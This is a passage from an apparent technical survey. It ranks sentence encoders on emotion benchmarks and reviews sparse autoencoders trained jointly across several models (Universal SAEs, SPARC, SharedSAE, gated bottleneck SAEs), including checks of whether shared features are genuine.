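| Gemini 001 | task-tuned | 0.638 | 0.499 | 0.600 |
| Sentence-T5 XXL | neither | 0.631 | 0.513 | 0.510 |
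| EmbeddingGemma | task-tuned | 0.603 | 0.524 | 0.590 |
| Voyage v3 Large | neither | 0.601 | 0.488 | 0.513 |
| Multilingual E5 Large Instruct | instruction-aware | 0.582 | 0.508 | 0.550 |
| Jina v4 | task-tuned | 0.563 | 0.432 | 0.515 |
| Nomic v2 | task-tuned | 0.476 | 0.369 | 0.537 |

KaLM, Linq, Qwen3 and OpenAI rank in the top six on all three theories, and Voyage, Jina and Nomic rank in the bottom four. The other encoders' ranks vary more. Gemini, for example, is ninth on Plutchik's emotions and first on Ekman's, although its lead over EmbeddingGemma is not statistically decisive. The rank correlation between the two word columns is about 0.86, but between either of them and the comment column it is below 0.5, and a correlation that weak could arise by chance with only twelve encoders.

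These shifts may have causes other than the theory, because the switch to Ekman's emotions also changes the inputs from words to sentences and the task from predicting ratings to choosing classes. Rating the same Reddit comments for valence, arousal and dominance would separate these factors.

Instruction-aware encoders lead on both word lists, but this may partly reflect their size. The four that do well have 7 to 12 billion parameters, while Multilingual E5, with 560 million, comes tenth and eighth. Size doesn't fully explain the rankings, though, because EmbeddingGemma has only 300 million parameters and comes fourth on Plutchik's emotions and second on the comments.

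The nearest-neighbour results are better evidence of which words an encoder treats as similar than the neural network results are. On valence, arousal and dominance, LLaMA Nemotron scores 0.653 with the neural network but 0.463 with nearest neighbours, and drops from fifth place to eleventh. Sentence-T5 XXL, a larger relative of ST5, falls only from 0.631 to 0.581 and rises from seventh place to third. Nemotron's vectors thus contain slightly more information about emotion, but emotion seems to have more influence on which words Sentence-T5 XXL places close together.

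### One dictionary for several models

Sparse autoencoders need no ratings or concept lists, but training a separate one on each encoder produces unrelated lists of features. Several groups have therefore trained one autoencoder on multiple models, so that each feature has the same number in every model.

Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, give each model i its own encoder matrix and each model j its own decoder matrix, with a single set of activations z in between:

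z = TopK(W⁽ⁱ⁾(x⁽ⁱ⁾ − b⁽ⁱ⁾))

x̂⁽ʲ⁾ = D⁽ʲ⁾z, for every model j

L = Σⱼ ‖x⁽ʲ⁾ − x̂⁽ʲ⁾‖

Here x⁽ⁱ⁾ is model i's vector for an input, and W, b and D are learned. Each training step picks one model at random, computes z from that model's vector, and uses z to approximate every model's vector for the same input.

Suppose one encoder places the text about a Spanish football club at (0.6, 0.8), and a second encoder has the same space rotated by a quarter turn, so it places the text at (−0.8, 0.6). The text's concept activations are z = (0.8, 0.6), with 0.8 for sport and 0.6 for Spain. The first encoder's decoder uses the directions (0, 1) for sport and (1, 0) for Spain, and rebuilds (0.6, 0.8) from z. The second encoder's decoder uses (−1, 0) for sport and (0, 1) for Spain, and rebuilds (−0.8, 0.6). The same activations therefore describe both vectors, although no coordinate means the same thing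 in both encoders. The encoders can also have different numbers of dimensions.

Thasarathan and colleagues tested this on three vision models, DINOv2, SigLIP and ViT, with 6,144 features. More than 1,000 features were active about equally often in all three models, though not necessarily on the same image regions. For the 100 or so features that contributed most, 50% to 80% of one model's activations coincided with activations in both other models, and the share was lower for features that contributed less. Some features were active only in DINOv2 and responded to perspective and depth, such as lines converging on a vanishing point.

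*SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) makes the sharing stricter by requiring all models to use the same k features for a given input, though each model keeps its own activations. It adds up the models' scores for each feature and selects the k features with the largest sums. The loss also requires each model's activations to rebuild the other models' vectors. The main experiments used DINO and the image and text halves of CLIP.

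To test whether a feature means the same in two models, Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues took the 50 images that activated it most in each model and compared their labels using a version of the Jaccard similarity. The average was 0.80 for their method and 0.22 for the universal autoencoder. Dropping the requirement to rebuild other models' vectors lowered the average only to 0.73, but letting each model use its own k features lowered it to 0.26. They also extended the method to ten encoders, including sentence encoders from the E5, GTE and Qwen families, and report that reconstruction across encoders remained stable. However, the 0.80 comes from the experiment with DINO and CLIP.

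Adding up raw scores brings back the problem of scale. Suppose model A scores three features 10, 8 and 0, and model B scores them 0, 0.8 and 0.6. The sums are 10, 8.8 and 0.6, so k = 1 selects the first feature, which B doesn't use at all. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) first divides each model's scores by the length of its score vector. The sums become 0.78, 1.42 and 0.60, which selects the second feature, which scores well in both models. In half of the training steps, it selects features using the scores of one randomly chosen model, so that the trained autoencoder also works with one model at a time.

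The shared dictionary was trained on four generative language models of about a billion parameters each (Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3). The models split text into tokens differently, so their vectors first had to be matched by the stretch of text they cover. Sentence encoders would not need this step because they output one vector per text. The shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance on average, compared with 83.1% for four separate autoencoders.

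Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, allow for concepts that only one model has. They project all vectors to the same number of dimensions and use one encoder for all models. A learned gate g, with a value between 0 and 1 for each feature, then divides every activation between a dictionary D common to all models and a private dictionary Dᵢ:

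x̂ᵢ = D(g ⊙ zᵢ) + Dᵢ((1 − g) ⊙ zᵢ)

The symbol ⊙ means feature-by-feature multiplication, so a gate of 0.9 sends 90% of a feature's activation to the common dictionary. On ViT, SigLIP and DINOv2, the common part alone explained about 54% of the variance, and both parts together explained 60%. Zhu and Luo compare the 54% with 20% for the universal autoencoder and 41% for SPARC. The comparison is uneven because those two figures measure how well one model's activations rebuild another model's vectors, whereas the 54% comes from rebuilding each model's vectors from its own activations. They tested only vision models and leave language models as an open question.

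### Shared by the models or imposed by the training?

A feature in a joint dictionary has a direction in every model, even if only one model represents the concept. Suppose encoder A represents sentiment, encoder B does not, and the happy texts in the training data are mostly about holidays. A's vectors activate a sentiment feature on these texts. Training then gives that feature the direction in B that best helps rebuild B's vectors, which in this case is "holidays". Someone who reads only the feature's name would wrongly conclude that both encoders represent sentiment.

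SPARC's agreement of 0.80 may come partly from its method, because most of it depends on forcing the same features to be active in every model. A control could pair each of encoder A's vectors with encoder B's vector for a different text. The paired vectors would then have nothing in common, but the selection rule would still activate the same features in both, so any remaining agreement would come from the method.

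Ognev and colleagues provide a more direct check by selecting features separately, from one model's scores at a time. They retrained SPARC on their four language models. With joint selection, SPARC's activations were more strongly correlated across models than SharedSAE's, but with separate selection SharedSAE's were more strongly correlated. Separate selection also reduced SPARC's explained variance from 73% to 61% on average, and from 63% to 25% for Gemma, but barely changed SharedSAE's. When 128 features were selected separately for each of the four models on the same piece of text, an average of 59 were common to all four.

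Even this agreement is not fully independent evidence, since the training rewards it. Ognev and colleagues therefore froze the dictionary and attached new models that had not been used to build it, training only each new model's own encoder, decoder and offsets. The new models reused the existing features about as consistently as the original four, but the features' effects on the models' output were less alike. Between models, scores for how clearly a description fits a feature correlated above 0.9, while scores for whether changing the feature had the described effect correlated at only about 0.4. The same feature may thus respond to the same texts in two models but affect their output differently.

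Training a separate autoencoder on each model provides another check, because neither model can influence the other's features. Thasarathan and colleagues looked for each shared feature in an autoencoder trained on one model alone and counted a cosine similarity above 0.5 as a match. They found matches for 23% of the features in SigLIP, 26% in DINOv2 and 38% in ViT. They suggest that joint training uncovers concepts that separate training misses, but some of the unmatched features could equally be products of the joint training. Two autoencoders trained on the same model also differ, so choosing between these explanations requires a baseline showing how many features match between two such autoencoders.

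CES avoids the problem for the concepts on its list, because one encoder cannot affect another's scores. To check a feature from a joint dictionary, one can collect new texts with and without the concept and train a simple classifier on each encoder's original vectors. For example, if the classifiers identify sentiment correctly 95% of the time from A's vectors but only 55% of the time from B's, where guessing would give 50%, the joint dictionary has probably imposed the feature on B.
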